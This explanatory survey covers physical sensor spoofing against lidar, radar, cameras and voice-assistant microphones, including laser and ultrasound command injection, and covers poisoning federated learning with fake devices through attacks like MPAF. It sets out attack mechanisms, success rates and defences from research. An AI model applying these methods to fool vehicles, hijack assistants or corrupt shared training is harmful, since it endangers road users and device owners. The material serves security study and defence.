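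They then used the network to choose where the points should go. Ordinary optimisation, which adjusts the positions step by step, worked about 30% of the time because it often got stuck on poor solutions. Starting from many positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In a simulator, the fake obstacle, about 5 metres ahead, made Apollo brake suddenly or stay stopped at a traffic light. This attack requires full knowledge of the network, but *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented one that works without it, using up to 200 points. So few points are probably enough because a detector must also recognise real cars that are mostly hidden behind other vehicles.

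### Hiding real objects, and what newer lidars changed

Lidars usually discard reflections from very close range, where their measurements are unreliable. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used this to hide objects. Its attack replaces an object's real reflections with false ones that appear to come from within that range, so the lidar discards them and the object is missing from its data.

This attack also depends on predicting when the lidar will fire. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested whether such prediction is still possible on nine lidars, including six newer models. Using better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 false points into a stationary VLP-16's scan from 2 to 10 metres away. That is enough to form the shape of a complete car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the network.

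The researchers could not draw a chosen shape on the other lidars. The Velodyne VLP-32c, also an older model, fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Many newer lidars randomly vary the time between pulses, mainly to keep nearby lidars from interfering with one another. The Livox Horizon varies it by up to 300 nanoseconds, which can misplace a false point by up to 45 metres. The Hesai XT32 uses pulse fingerprinting, apparently sending two pulses for each measurement and accepting only echoes with the right gap between them.

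Sato and colleagues therefore developed a removal attack that needs no prediction. It floods the lidar with pulses, so a false pulse arrives during almost every measurement and moves the real point to a random distance. The table shows how many false points they injected into five of the lidars and how many real points the flood removed.

| Lidar | Obstacle to the attacker | False points injected | Real points removed |
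|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523, in a chosen shape | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711, in pairs | 8,778 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203, scattered | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182, scattered | About 19,200 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

Random timing spoils the shape of a fake car but does little to stop a flood, because the flood doesn't depend on timing. In an outdoor test with stationary equipment, the flood hid five real cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 scans.

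The researchers also modelled these effects on recorded road data. Without random timing, a fake car fooled five detector designs 80% to 100% of the time. Random timing reduced the average rates to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered as much as the sensor. One detector design still found the fake car every time when trained on the nuScenes dataset, but the version used by Apollo found it only 10% of the time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which makes it hard to hide a real car from that detector but easy to make it detect a fake one.

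Unlike random timing, fingerprinting protects better against removal than against injection. It reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average, because about 100 false points that match the shape of a car are often enough for a detector to report one. But removing 100 points from a real car leaves most of it visible. In simulated drives at 40 km/h towards a stopped car, the flood caused a crash in all ten trials with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios when it began 18 metres or more before the car. There were no crashes with the XT32.

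### Tests on moving cars

Until 2025, no published test had attacked the lidar of a car approaching at more than 5 km/h. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an earlier attack, PLA-LiDAR, that researchers tested with the attacker's and target's vehicles moving at similar speeds, so the attacker hardly had to adjust their aim.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe attacking a car as it approached at up to 60 km/h on a private road. Their roadside device locates the lidar by its infrared light and turns to follow it. Its parts cost about $2,300, and the instruments and laptop that ran it cost about $11,400 more. The car's lidar scanned a pedestrian standing beside the lane near the device. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away.

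They also found a way to get around fingerprinting. A laser that fires very fast matches the fingerprint more often by chance, but it soon overheats and weakens. The new attack therefore fires mainly when the lidar is scanning the target and lets the laser cool in between. With stationary equipment, it removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on the XT32 and on another fingerprinted lidar, the Hesai AT128.

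| Test | Lidar | Speed of the target | Attacker's distance | Points controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, fake obstacle | VLP-16 | Stationary | Indoors | About 60 | Detected about 75% of the time, in recorded data |
| *You Can't See Me*, removal | VLP-16 | 5 km/h | Up to 10 m | About 4,000 at most | 92.7% success at removing 90% of an obstacle's points |
| Sato and colleagues, fake car | VLP-16 | Stationary | 2–10 m | Over 6,000 | Detected 80% to 100% of the time, in modelled data |
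| Sato and colleagues, flood | Livox Horizon | 60 km/h | Up to 110 m | At least 97% of the pedestrian's points, from 20 to 70 m away | Hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time over that range |
| The same study, against fingerprinting | Hesai AT128 | 60 km/h | Up to 110 m | Over 96% within a 20° angle when stationary | Hid the pedestrian 100% of the time beyond 40 m, 50% at 20–30 m |
| The same study, fake wall | VLP-32c | 60 km/h | Up to 110 m | About 1,000 at 20–30 m | Wall appeared in the lidar data |

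A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before braking starts. An attack that hides a pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away, as the flood on the Livox Horizon did, leaves too little room to stop. The close-range result against fingerprinting is weaker than it looks, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres even without an attack.

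Driving software did not control the car in these high-speed tests. In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car, although it normally stopped 7 metres away, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. That vehicle used the older VLP-32c lidar and detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. Each step from false light to a crash therefore has some experimental support, but nobody has yet shown the whole sequence at road speed with a newer lidar and a neural detector. Neither study covered the proprietary lidars that Waymo uses in its robotaxis and does not sell.

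### How radar attacks differ

Most car radars send a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. While the echo travels back, the outgoing wave keeps rising, so the difference between the two frequencies grows with distance. If the frequency rises by k hertz per second and the difference is f hertz, then

distance = speed of light × f / (2k)

Suppose the frequency rises by 1 megahertz per microsecond. The echo from a car 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds to return, and the outgoing wave's frequency rises by 200 kilohertz in that time. The radar measures speed from small changes in the echo between one chirp and the next.

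The device in *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency and reflects it. In the example, raising the echo's frequency by 100 kilohertz halves the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies, so the car seems to be 15 metres away instead of 30. A radar attacker can therefore make an object seem closer than the attacker's device without predicting the signal, which a lidar attacker cannot do.

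The shift also changes the apparent speed, so the attacker has to adjust it finely. On a 24-gigahertz radar with the chirp above, a further shift of 1.6 kilohertz changes the measured speed by 10 metres per second but the distance by only 24 centimetres, so the attacker can set speed and distance almost independently. The device also strengthens the signal as the fake object gets closer, to match how a real echo would change.

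Vennam and colleagues tested this on a commercial 24-gigahertz radar. They put the radar on a moving car and the device on a tripod, and added 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the measured speed at ranges of up to about 100 metres. The paper reports median "success rates" of 98.2% for distance and 97.3% for speed, which measure how close the false values came to the intended ones, not how often the attack worked.

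Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, transmitted their own signals instead. Their system listens to a few of the radar's transmissions, works out their pattern and predicts the next ones. It can then do three things:

- Add an object, by sending a copy of the chirp that looks like an echo.
- Hide an object, by adding interference around it. Many radars detect an object only if its echo stands out from the surrounding noise, so more noise can make a real echo fall below the threshold.
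- Move an object, by hiding the real one and adding a fake one elsewhere.

In one test with both cars moving, the attacker's car, driving at 13 metres per second, was pulling away from the victim's slower car, but the victim's radar showed it approaching. The researchers built the radar themselves, and their equipment worked at 1.5 gigahertz, whereas modern car radars use 76 to 81 gigahertz. At 1.5 gigahertz, 90% of the fake objects appeared within 9.7 metres of the intended distance. In simulations of a full-scale radar, 90% were within 1.1 metres.

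*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on real car radars at higher frequencies, from 76 to 78 gigahertz. The attacks created moving phantom objects and used noise to hide real ones.

### Authenticating the signal

Random timing and fingerprinting are simple forms of authentication because they help a sensor recognise its own signal. Manufacturers could strengthen both, but random timing is easier because strengthening it barely affects range or eye safety. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules limit their total power. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting the power among N pulses divides the lidar's range by √N, so four pulses would halve it.

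Radars could also vary their chirps at random, although Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial car radar that did. When they made the victim radar start each set of chirps at a random time, their fake objects no longer appeared where intended. They still hid the real car by spreading interference over about 1,000 metres of range. As with lidar, randomness protects much better against precisely placed fake objects than against attempts to hide real ones.

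Authentication is weakest when the attacker returns the sensor's own signal. The mmSpoof device sends back whatever the radar transmits, including any secret pattern in it, and stops when the radar pauses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) did something similar to lidar using only flat mirrors. A mirror redirects the lidar's beam, so the lidar places points where nothing exists or misses the object behind the mirror. A fingerprint would not expose the mirror, because the light came from the lidar. In tests with Autoware and a driving simulator, the mirrors disrupted object detection and caused dangerous driving.

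### Checking whether the scene is physically possible

A real car blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. The 2020 study that needed only 200 points also proposed a defence called CARLO, which looks for objects that don't block the view as they should. If the lidar's pulses pass through a supposed car and reflect off the road behind it, the car is probably fake. The check works well against an attacker who can add only a few false points, because they leave gaps. Sato and colleagues showed that an attacker can fill those gaps on a VLP-16 by adding enough points to form a complete car. Such checks may still be useful on newer lidars, where false points scatter.

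Radar software could expose a crude fake by checking whether an object's speed agrees with its change in distance. But in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) faked both values together so that the phantom moved like a real vehicle. They sent their signals over cables in a laboratory, and mmSpoof later faked both values through the air.

A flood is easier to notice because it fills part of the scan with random points, which seldom happens in normal driving. But detecting it does not bring back the missing pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the flooded points contain almost no information about the original scene. It proposes using a neural network to reconstruct the scene from earlier data, the full record of light reaching the sensor. A simpler response is to treat the affected area as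 unknown and slow down. This prevents a high-speed crash but lets an attacker hold up traffic.

### When does combining sensors help?

Many cars combine lidar, radar and cameras, which is called sensor fusion. If a car has one sensor of each kind and an attacker controls one of them, how well fusion protects the car depends on how the software handles disagreement between the sensors.

| The car brakes if | The attacker adds a fake object | The attacker hides a real object |
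|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports an obstacle | It brakes needlessly | It still brakes |
| All three report it | It drives on safely | It crashes |
| At least two report it | It drives on safely | It still brakes |

With either of the first two rules, one sensor's false report can decide the result. The third rule prevents this only if both other sensors work well in the current conditions. In thick fog, the camera and the lidar may both fail, which leaves the car dependent on its radar. Attackers can also target several sensors at once, including cameras.

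Real systems usually give more weight to the sensor expected to be most accurate, often the lidar, rather than taking a simple vote. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, finds that hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision when the fusion relies mainly on the lidar. A second lidar may not help much. Sato and colleagues note that manufacturers avoid overlapping lidar beams because they interfere with each other, so often only one lidar covers a given area.

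A camera can also appear to confirm a false lidar object, because it measures direction much better than distance. If an attacker adds lidar points in line with a real car but at a different distance, the camera image may seem to match them. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work that fooled a combined camera and lidar system, but they left testing their own attack on cars with several kinds of sensor for later work.

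Fusion works best when the second sensor measures something the attacker cannot easily influence. Self-driving cars also use lidar to find their own position, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false points to shift the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, with three popular matching methods. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made such attacks work in city streets and indoors, where they had often failed because the scans contained so much real detail. They also built a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with inertial sensors, which track the car's motion from its acceleration and turning and are not affected by laser pulses from the roadside. The comparison detected the attacks and reduced the position error, but it cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian, because inertial sensors measure only the car's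 own movement.

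## How can cameras and microphones be fed false signals?

Cameras and microphones send out no signal, so they cannot check what they receive by looking for their own signal in an echo, as lidar and radar can. They also respond to some things that people cannot see or hear. A camera can record stripes on a road sign that looks normal to the driver, and a microphone can record a command in a room that seems silent. Researchers have controlled complete voice assistants this way from up to 110 metres away. The evidence for cameras is less complete. In the most realistic outdoor test, a recognition model misread a stop sign in most frames from a camera on a moving car, but no driving software acted on the result.

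### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Most cameras use CMOS image sensors, which are cheap and usually capture an image row by row from top to bottom. This is called a rolling shutter. A brief flash brightens only the rows that the sensor is exposing at that moment, so it appears as a stripe. A light that flickers more than about 50 to 90 times a second looks steady to people.

The size of the stripe depends on three times:

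rows in the stripe ≈ (exposure time of a row + length of the flash) / delay between rows

Suppose a sensor with 1,088 rows starts exposing a new row every 30 microseconds and exposes each for 1 millisecond. A 0.2-millisecond flash then produces a stripe about 40 rows high. With a 4-millisecond exposure, the same flash spreads over about 140 rows, and the stripe becomes faint and blurred. The attack therefore works best with short exposures, which car cameras need to avoid motion blur.

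Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, shone a flickering laser into camera lenses in a laboratory, using equipment that cost less than $90. The laser produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including a webcam, a surveillance camera and an iPhone 7, but not in those from an eighth camera with a global shutter, which exposes every row at once.

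To measure the effect on object detection, the researchers recorded stripes from the surveillance camera and added them to existing driving and security footage. At the most effective settings, the stripes hid up to 90% of objects from SSD, a fast detector, and up to 65% from the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN. The laser was not synchronised with the camera, so the attacker could not choose which objects to hide. The simulation left out some things a real camera might do during an attack, such as adjusting its exposure.

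Aiming a laser at the lens of a moving car is difficult, so another approach is to light the object instead. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used flickering LEDs to make image classifiers give a chosen wrong answer, with success rates of up to 84%. A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, however, and software might notice a fault if the reading keeps changing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system called GhostStripe to keep the wrong reading stable:

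1. An LED beside the sign repeats its flicker at the camera's frame rate, so the stripes do not drift up or down the image.
2. A roadside rangefinder tracks the car. From its distance, the system works out where the sign will appear in the image and how large it will be, and adjusts the flicker to match.
3. To choose which wrong sign the car reads, the attacker also clips a small sensor to the camera's power wire. It detects the start of each frame and signals the LED by radio.

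The third step requires access to the car, for example through a dishonest mechanic. Guo and colleagues tested both versions outdoors in daylight on a camera from Apollo's reference design. They drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, and the whole sign was in the camera's view from 32 to 10 metres away.

| Light on the stop sign | Frames misread | Frames with the same wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
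| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none |
| Designed stripes, no timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe without the sensor in the car | 81.5%, or 73.4% if the attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights | About 50% |
| GhostStripe with the sensor | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2%, or 82.4% without the weights |

In the last row, the model misread the sign as "priority road", the reading the researchers had chosen. Performance did not noticeably change at 20 and 30 km/h. Other signs were harder to attack. In a stationary test with a "yield" sign, the version of the attack without the sensor never worked when the attacker did not know the model's weights.

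The test was more realistic for the camera than for the rest of the car, because the sign classifier was a small eight-layer network that the researchers had trained themselves. The attacker needs at least a working copy of the victim's classifier to design the stripes, and can target only one car at a time. Direct sunlight on the sign can also overpower the LED.

### Changing the shutter or detecting the stripes

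A global shutter removes the stripes, as the eighth camera in the laser experiment showed, but a bright light can still blind the camera. Global shutters also cost more. A cheaper change might be to read the rows in a random order, which would scatter each stripe across the image. Guo and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

Software can look for the stripes instead, but measuring how much the image changes between frames works poorly. In one of Köhler and colleagues' comparisons, a threshold that caught every attempt to blind the camera caught only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. They then added a small classifier to the first layer of an object detector. It correctly labeled 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames as normal or attacked, and increased the running time by less than 2%.

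The stripes in the training and test frames all came from one camera, so the classifier might do worse on stripes from other cameras. It also raised up to 11 false alarms in 3,560 frames, which a camera taking 25 frames a second records in under two and a half minutes. A car would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

A second camera with a different exposure time or lens would usually record different stripes. As with other sensor combinations, this helps only if the software gives the second reading enough weight. Apollo's traffic-light recognition, for example, mainly uses its telephoto camera, with the wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera. A digital map that lists road signs could expose a false reading, but not at temporary roadworks or in unmapped places.

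### Sound that misleads image stabilisation

Sound can mislead the inertial sensors that many cameras use to measure their own shaking. A stabiliser uses these measurements to move the lens or adjust the image to compensate. Inside the sensor, a tiny mass shifts when the camera moves, but sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate even if the camera is still.

The sensor reads the position of the mass at regular intervals. If the vibration repeats exactly once per interval, every reading catches the mass at the same point in its swing, and the sensor reports a steady movement. The stabiliser corrects for a movement that never happened and so blurs the picture. For a false rotation,

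blur in pixels = distance from the centre of rotation × false rotation speed × exposure time

A false rotation of 1 radian per second smears a point 1,000 pixels from the centre across 10 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, looked for blurs that would make a detector miss an object, report one that was not there or misclassify one. The search used only the detector's predictions and confidence scores, not its weights. They first simulated the blur on 400 road images and tested five detectors, including the one in Apollo. They could hide every object they targeted, and could make the detectors report a non-existent road user, traffic light or stop sign 87.9% of the time.

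They then played the sound at a Samsung S20 phone in a moving vehicle and ran object detectors on its pictures. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time at hiding an object, 43.7% at creating one and 43.1% at changing one. Hiding is probably easier because almost any strong blur destroys an object's outline, while a false object needs a particular shape. They used the phone in place of a car's camera, so the result applies only to cars whose cameras stabilise the image using similar sensors.

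A sound-absorbing case would help protect the sensor by weakening the vibration, and a filter could remove the vibration before the sensor takes its readings. Taking readings at slightly irregular intervals would stop the vibration from looking like a steady movement. A camera could also compare readings from two inertial sensors with different natural frequencies, because a single tone would not affect both in the same way.

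### Radio interference inside the camera

An image sensor sends each picture to a processor row by row over a short cable, which can pick up radio waves. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found that interference with this cable can recolour much of a picture by corrupting very little data.

They worked out the cause on a Raspberry Pi. Each row of the image arrives with an error check, and the computer discards any row that fails and stores the next good row in its place. This distorts the colours because each point on the sensor measures only one colour. Odd rows alternate between blue and green, and even rows between green and red. After one lost row, the processor treats blue-green rows as green-red and vice versa, which gives the rest of the image a purple tint. Losing a second row corrects the colours from that point on, so two losses can produce a coloured band. If many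 rows are lost, one picture can contain parts of two successive frames.

The researchers caused these faults in eight ordinary cameras of five kinds, in their original cases, from up to 30 centimetres away. In the best results, a single band hid, created or changed objects in 98.5% of attempts against object detectors and 80.4% against face detectors. In most of the tests, the attacker could not choose the resulting error. At this range, an attacker must place a device on or near the camera, perhaps while a car is parked. The researchers built a small one for less than $40.

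Shielding the cable should help, because a probe caused glitches when held over the cable but not at two other points. The software could also handle lost rows better. The error check correctly detected the corrupted rows, but the software then closed the gaps they left, which caused the damage. Leaving each gap open, or filling it with a copy of the nearest row of the same type, would keep the colours in order.

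That repair does not help if the interference enters before the image becomes digital. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the analogue part of CMOS sensors in this way in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. The altered picture passes the usual integrity checks because the data was already false before they were applied. Replacing the rolling shutter does not solve the problem either. Researchers have disrupted barcode reading by injecting signals into CCD sensors, which normally have global shutters.

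*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes a check inside the sensor. Many sensors have some pixels under an opaque cover. Light cannot reach them, so they should always read as black, and any other value points to electrical interference. The experiments used a Raspberry Pi camera, with a 3-watt transmitter 5 centimetres from the sensor in the standard set-up. Most commercial sensors do not give users access to the covered pixels, so the manufacturer would usually have to add the check.

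*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) adds interference stripes to video in software rather than by attacking a camera, and adjusts their position and width to confuse programs that follow objects from frame to frame. This shows which patterns would do harm, but a real transmitter might not produce them so precisely. A review of electromagnetic attacks, *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (2026), argues that researchers should move beyond finding vulnerable devices one by one and develop more general theory and defences.

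### How ultrasound becomes a spoken command

An attacker can send a voice assistant a command as ultrasound, which people cannot hear because it is above about 20 kilohertz. Voice assistants filter ultrasound out of their recordings, but only after the signal has passed through the microphone and its amplifier. These can create a copy of the command in the audible frequency range, which the filter does not remove.

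An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound it receives. A real one also adds a small amount of the sound's square. If s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants,

output = A·s + B·s²

The attacker takes a recorded command m and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f:

s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft)

Since cos²x = ½ + ½cos(2x), squaring gives

s² = ½ + m + ½m² + (terms at very high frequencies)

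The command m is now present at its original frequencies. The constant ½ carries no sound, and ½m² is a distortion that stays small if the command varies the tone only slightly. The filter removes the high-frequency terms and passes the command to the speech recogniser.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, tested this on 16 kinds of device with seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. They tested whole products, nearly always in a laboratory. All but one of the devices correctly transcribed a command at distances from 4 centimetres for an iPhone 6s to 1.75 metres for an iPhone 4s. An Audi Q3 accepted a navigation command from 10 centimetres. Background noise reduced the success rate. An Apple Watch executed "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

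Some voice assistants are meant to respond only to their owner's voice, but this protection proved weak. After researchers trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 others also activated it.

Other groups have sent inaudible commands over longer distances. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Turning up the volume doesn't extend the range much, because loudspeakers also square part of the signal, which makes the command audible. Spreading the signal over many small speakers reduces this problem. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), such an array controlled Alexa and Google Now devices from up to 7.6 metres away.

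### How light becomes a spoken command

A laser can carry a command much further. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's brightness in step with a recorded voice and aimed it at a microphone's opening. The microphone produced the same signal as if someone had spoken.

The small microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane and a chip that converts its movement into a voltage. To find out which part responds to light, the researchers opened a microphone and lit each part separately. The chip responded most strongly, because light creates a current in its circuits. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, lighting it had no effect, but lighting the membrane still produced a signal. They think the light makes the membrane vibrate. An attack through the microphone's opening probably uses both effects.

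They tested 17 voice-controlled products and counted a distance as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. The table compares some of their results with those of the ultrasound tests, but only roughly, because the models differ.

| Type of device | Ultrasound (2017) | Laser of 60 milliwatts (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | Amazon Echo, 1.65 m | Amazon Echo, at least 50 m |
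| Tablet | iPad mini 4, 0.92 m | Sixth-generation iPad, 20 m |
| iPhone | iPhone 7 Plus, 0.18 m | iPhone XR, 10 m |
| Samsung phone | Galaxy S6 edge, 0.36 m | Galaxy S9, 5 m |

The laser attack may work on the Echo from more than 50 metres, which was the full length of the test corridor. At 5 milliwatts, the US legal limit for a laser pointer, a laser delivered commands to a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from the far end of a 110-metre corridor.

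In the most realistic test, the researchers aimed from a bell tower at a Google Home on a window sill 75 metres away. The command worked through a closed double-glazed window, at night and in some wind. This attack needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim through a telephoto lens, so a phone in someone's hand is a much harder target than a speaker by a window.

An attacker who controls the speaker can also control whatever the owner has connected to it. The researchers opened a smart lock that set no limit on wrong guesses by trying four-digit codes one after another. Each guess took about 13 seconds, or 36 hours for all 10,000 codes. They also unlocked a Tesla through a third-party app, but could not start it without the key nearby.

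### Filters, several microphones and confirmation

The most direct defence against ultrasound is a microphone that does not respond to it. The iPhone 6 Plus is some evidence that ordinary products can come close, since it was the only device that never transcribed an ultrasonic command, and its assistant activated only from 2 centimetres away. A device with an ordinary microphone could detect the ultrasound before the filter removes it, then subtract the copy that the ultrasound creates.

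Software can also look for the distortion that squaring leaves. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real recordings from ultrasonic ones, and it sorted all 14 test recordings correctly. This is very little evidence, because every recording was of the phrase "Hey Siri" in a synthetic voice. An attacker who knew about the classifier could try to shape the signal to reduce the distortion.

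An opaque barrier inside the microphone can block light while letting sound travel around it. The resin experiment suggests that the barrier must shield the membrane as well as the chip. Cloth over the opening is a weaker defence. A Google Home Mini with a cloth cover still responded to commands sent by light from 20 metres, though it missed some at 25 metres and all at 27.

Comparing the signals from several microphones should expose a narrow laser beam, because a voice in the room reaches all of them and the beam reaches only one. All the products that Sugawara and colleagues tested had more than one microphone, yet they acted on a signal from just one. A device that made the comparison could still be vulnerable to a wider beam, since the researchers controlled a Google Home from 10 metres with a modified laser flashlight that lit the whole device.

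Asking for confirmation works against both attacks because it does not depend on how the false command got in. An assistant could ask a random question before unlocking a door, and an attacker outside a closed window could not hear it. A spoken code is weaker because someone may overhear it, but a limit on wrong guesses, such as the three Alexa already allowed, would have prevented the 36-hour attack on the lock. Recognising the owner's voice is less reliable. The phones and tablets checked the voice only on the wake phrase, and the researchers found a ready-made synthetic voice that passed this check on all four devices they tried.

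### Do the older results apply to current products?

The distances measured in 2017 and 2020 are a poor guide to the phones and speakers on sale in 2026. In the original tests, devices running the same assistant differed greatly because they had different microphones, and a manufacturer can change the microphone without announcing it. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the assistant's name whether a new model is vulnerable. The physical effects still exist, so each model needs its own test.

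Replacing a speech recogniser with a multimodal model, which can take in sound and images directly, does not remove the false signal, because the model receives its data from the same kinds of microphone and camera. It might flag a strange request that an older assistant would have carried out, but it might also recognise a distorted command that an older one would have missed. Tests on older assistants therefore cannot show how a multimodal one would respond.

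## How do fake devices corrupt shared training?

Sensor spoofing gives one device false data, but in shared training an attacker can invent whole devices. In simulations, ten fake devices ruined a model that 1,000 real ones were training, because the server averaged all the updates it received. Better ways of combining the updates help, but most work only up to a certain number of fakes, and an attacker can add more by creating false accounts, which cost far less than phones. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could enrol enough fakes in a real service.

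### Why identities are hard to keep unique

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes a machine from the identities it presents to others. Many networks protect themselves by giving the same task to several machines, assuming that most are honest. A Sybil attack defeats this protection by making one attacker appear to be many machines, so the network may unknowingly give that attacker every copy of the task.

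Douceur showed that a large network cannot prevent this without a trusted authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. Without an authority, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different machines is to set a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. He found three problems with this:

- Machines differ in power. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest device, so a computer with 50 times its resources can support 50 identities.
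- The network must test every identity at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can pass the test, free its resources and pass again under another name, as often as it likes.
- Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit any number of others.

Extra identities also reduce the share of attacking machines a system can tolerate. If it can tolerate 20% false identities and each attacking machine can pose as ten devices, it can tolerate only 2% attacking machines.

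Federated learning already has a central server that could act as the authority, but the server still needs a way to tell a real phone from a program imitating one.

### One round of training

Federated learning repeats the same few steps, often hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
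3. Each device sends back its update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The server combines the updates and adds the result to the model.

The usual aggregation rule, federated averaging, gives more weight to devices with more data. If device k has s_k training examples, all the chosen devices together have S, and Δ_k is the device's update, then

new weights = old weights + Σ (s_k / S) × Δ_k

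*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that because the server never sees the data, an attacker can gain influence by inflating the number of examples as well as by adding devices.

Suppose 100 devices with equal amounts of data each send an update for a single weight. Ninety honest devices each send +1, and ten fakes each send −9. The total is 90 − 90 = 0, so the fakes cancel the honest updates and the weight does not change. If the fakes each send −19 instead, the average is −1, and the weight moves in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

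If 99 honest devices each send an update of 1, a single malicious device can bring the average to zero by sending −99. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant who knows the other updates can set the average to any value. A server can prevent this by capping the size of each update, which is known as norm bounding or clipping. With a cap of 1, ten fake devices among 90 honest ones can lower the average only from 1 to 0.8, and the attacker needs 90 fakes to bring it to zero. Fake devices are therefore most useful to an attacker when the server limits how much each device can affect the average.

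Fake devices also help an attacker who wants the model to make one particular error. Fung and colleagues trained a simple digit-reading model on ten honest devices, each holding images of a different digit, and added fakes that labelled images of 1 as 7. One fake made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The set-up favoured the attacker because only one honest device had images of 1s, so two fakes outnumbered it.

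### MPAF: pulling the model towards a bad one

An attacker who controls only fake devices has no real data and cannot see the honest devices' updates. But the fakes receive the current model, because the server sends it to every device it picks. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) presents an attack that needs only this model.

The attacker first chooses a bad model w′ with the same structure, for example one with random weights. In each round, every fake compares the current model w with w′ and sends

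λ × (w′ − w)

where λ is a large number that amplifies the update. Sending random noise works less well against defences, probably because the noise points in a different direction each round and partly cancels out. MPAF keeps the same target throughout.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 real devices and tested the attack on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and shopping records. They express the number of fakes as a percentage of the real devices, so 1% means 10 fakes. With plain averaging, 1% was enough to reduce all three models to random guessing, even in the random-noise attack. They set λ to a million, so the model would have far overshot w′ instead of settling there.

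They also tested the trimmed mean, which removes the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging, and gave the server the exact number of fakes. On the shopping records, MPAF still reduced accuracy by 32% with 10% fakes and by 49% with 25%, while the simpler attacks reduced it by at most 4% with 10% fakes. Trimming fails because it removes equal numbers of values from both ends. If 100 fakes all send very high values, the server discards them along with the 100 lowest honest values, so the average of the rest is too high. The error is small, but the next round adds another in the same direction.

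When the updates were clipped before trimming, the best accuracy under attack on the clothing pictures was still only 68%, compared with 85% without an attack. A tighter clipping limit weakened the fake devices' updates but also limited what the honest devices could contribute.

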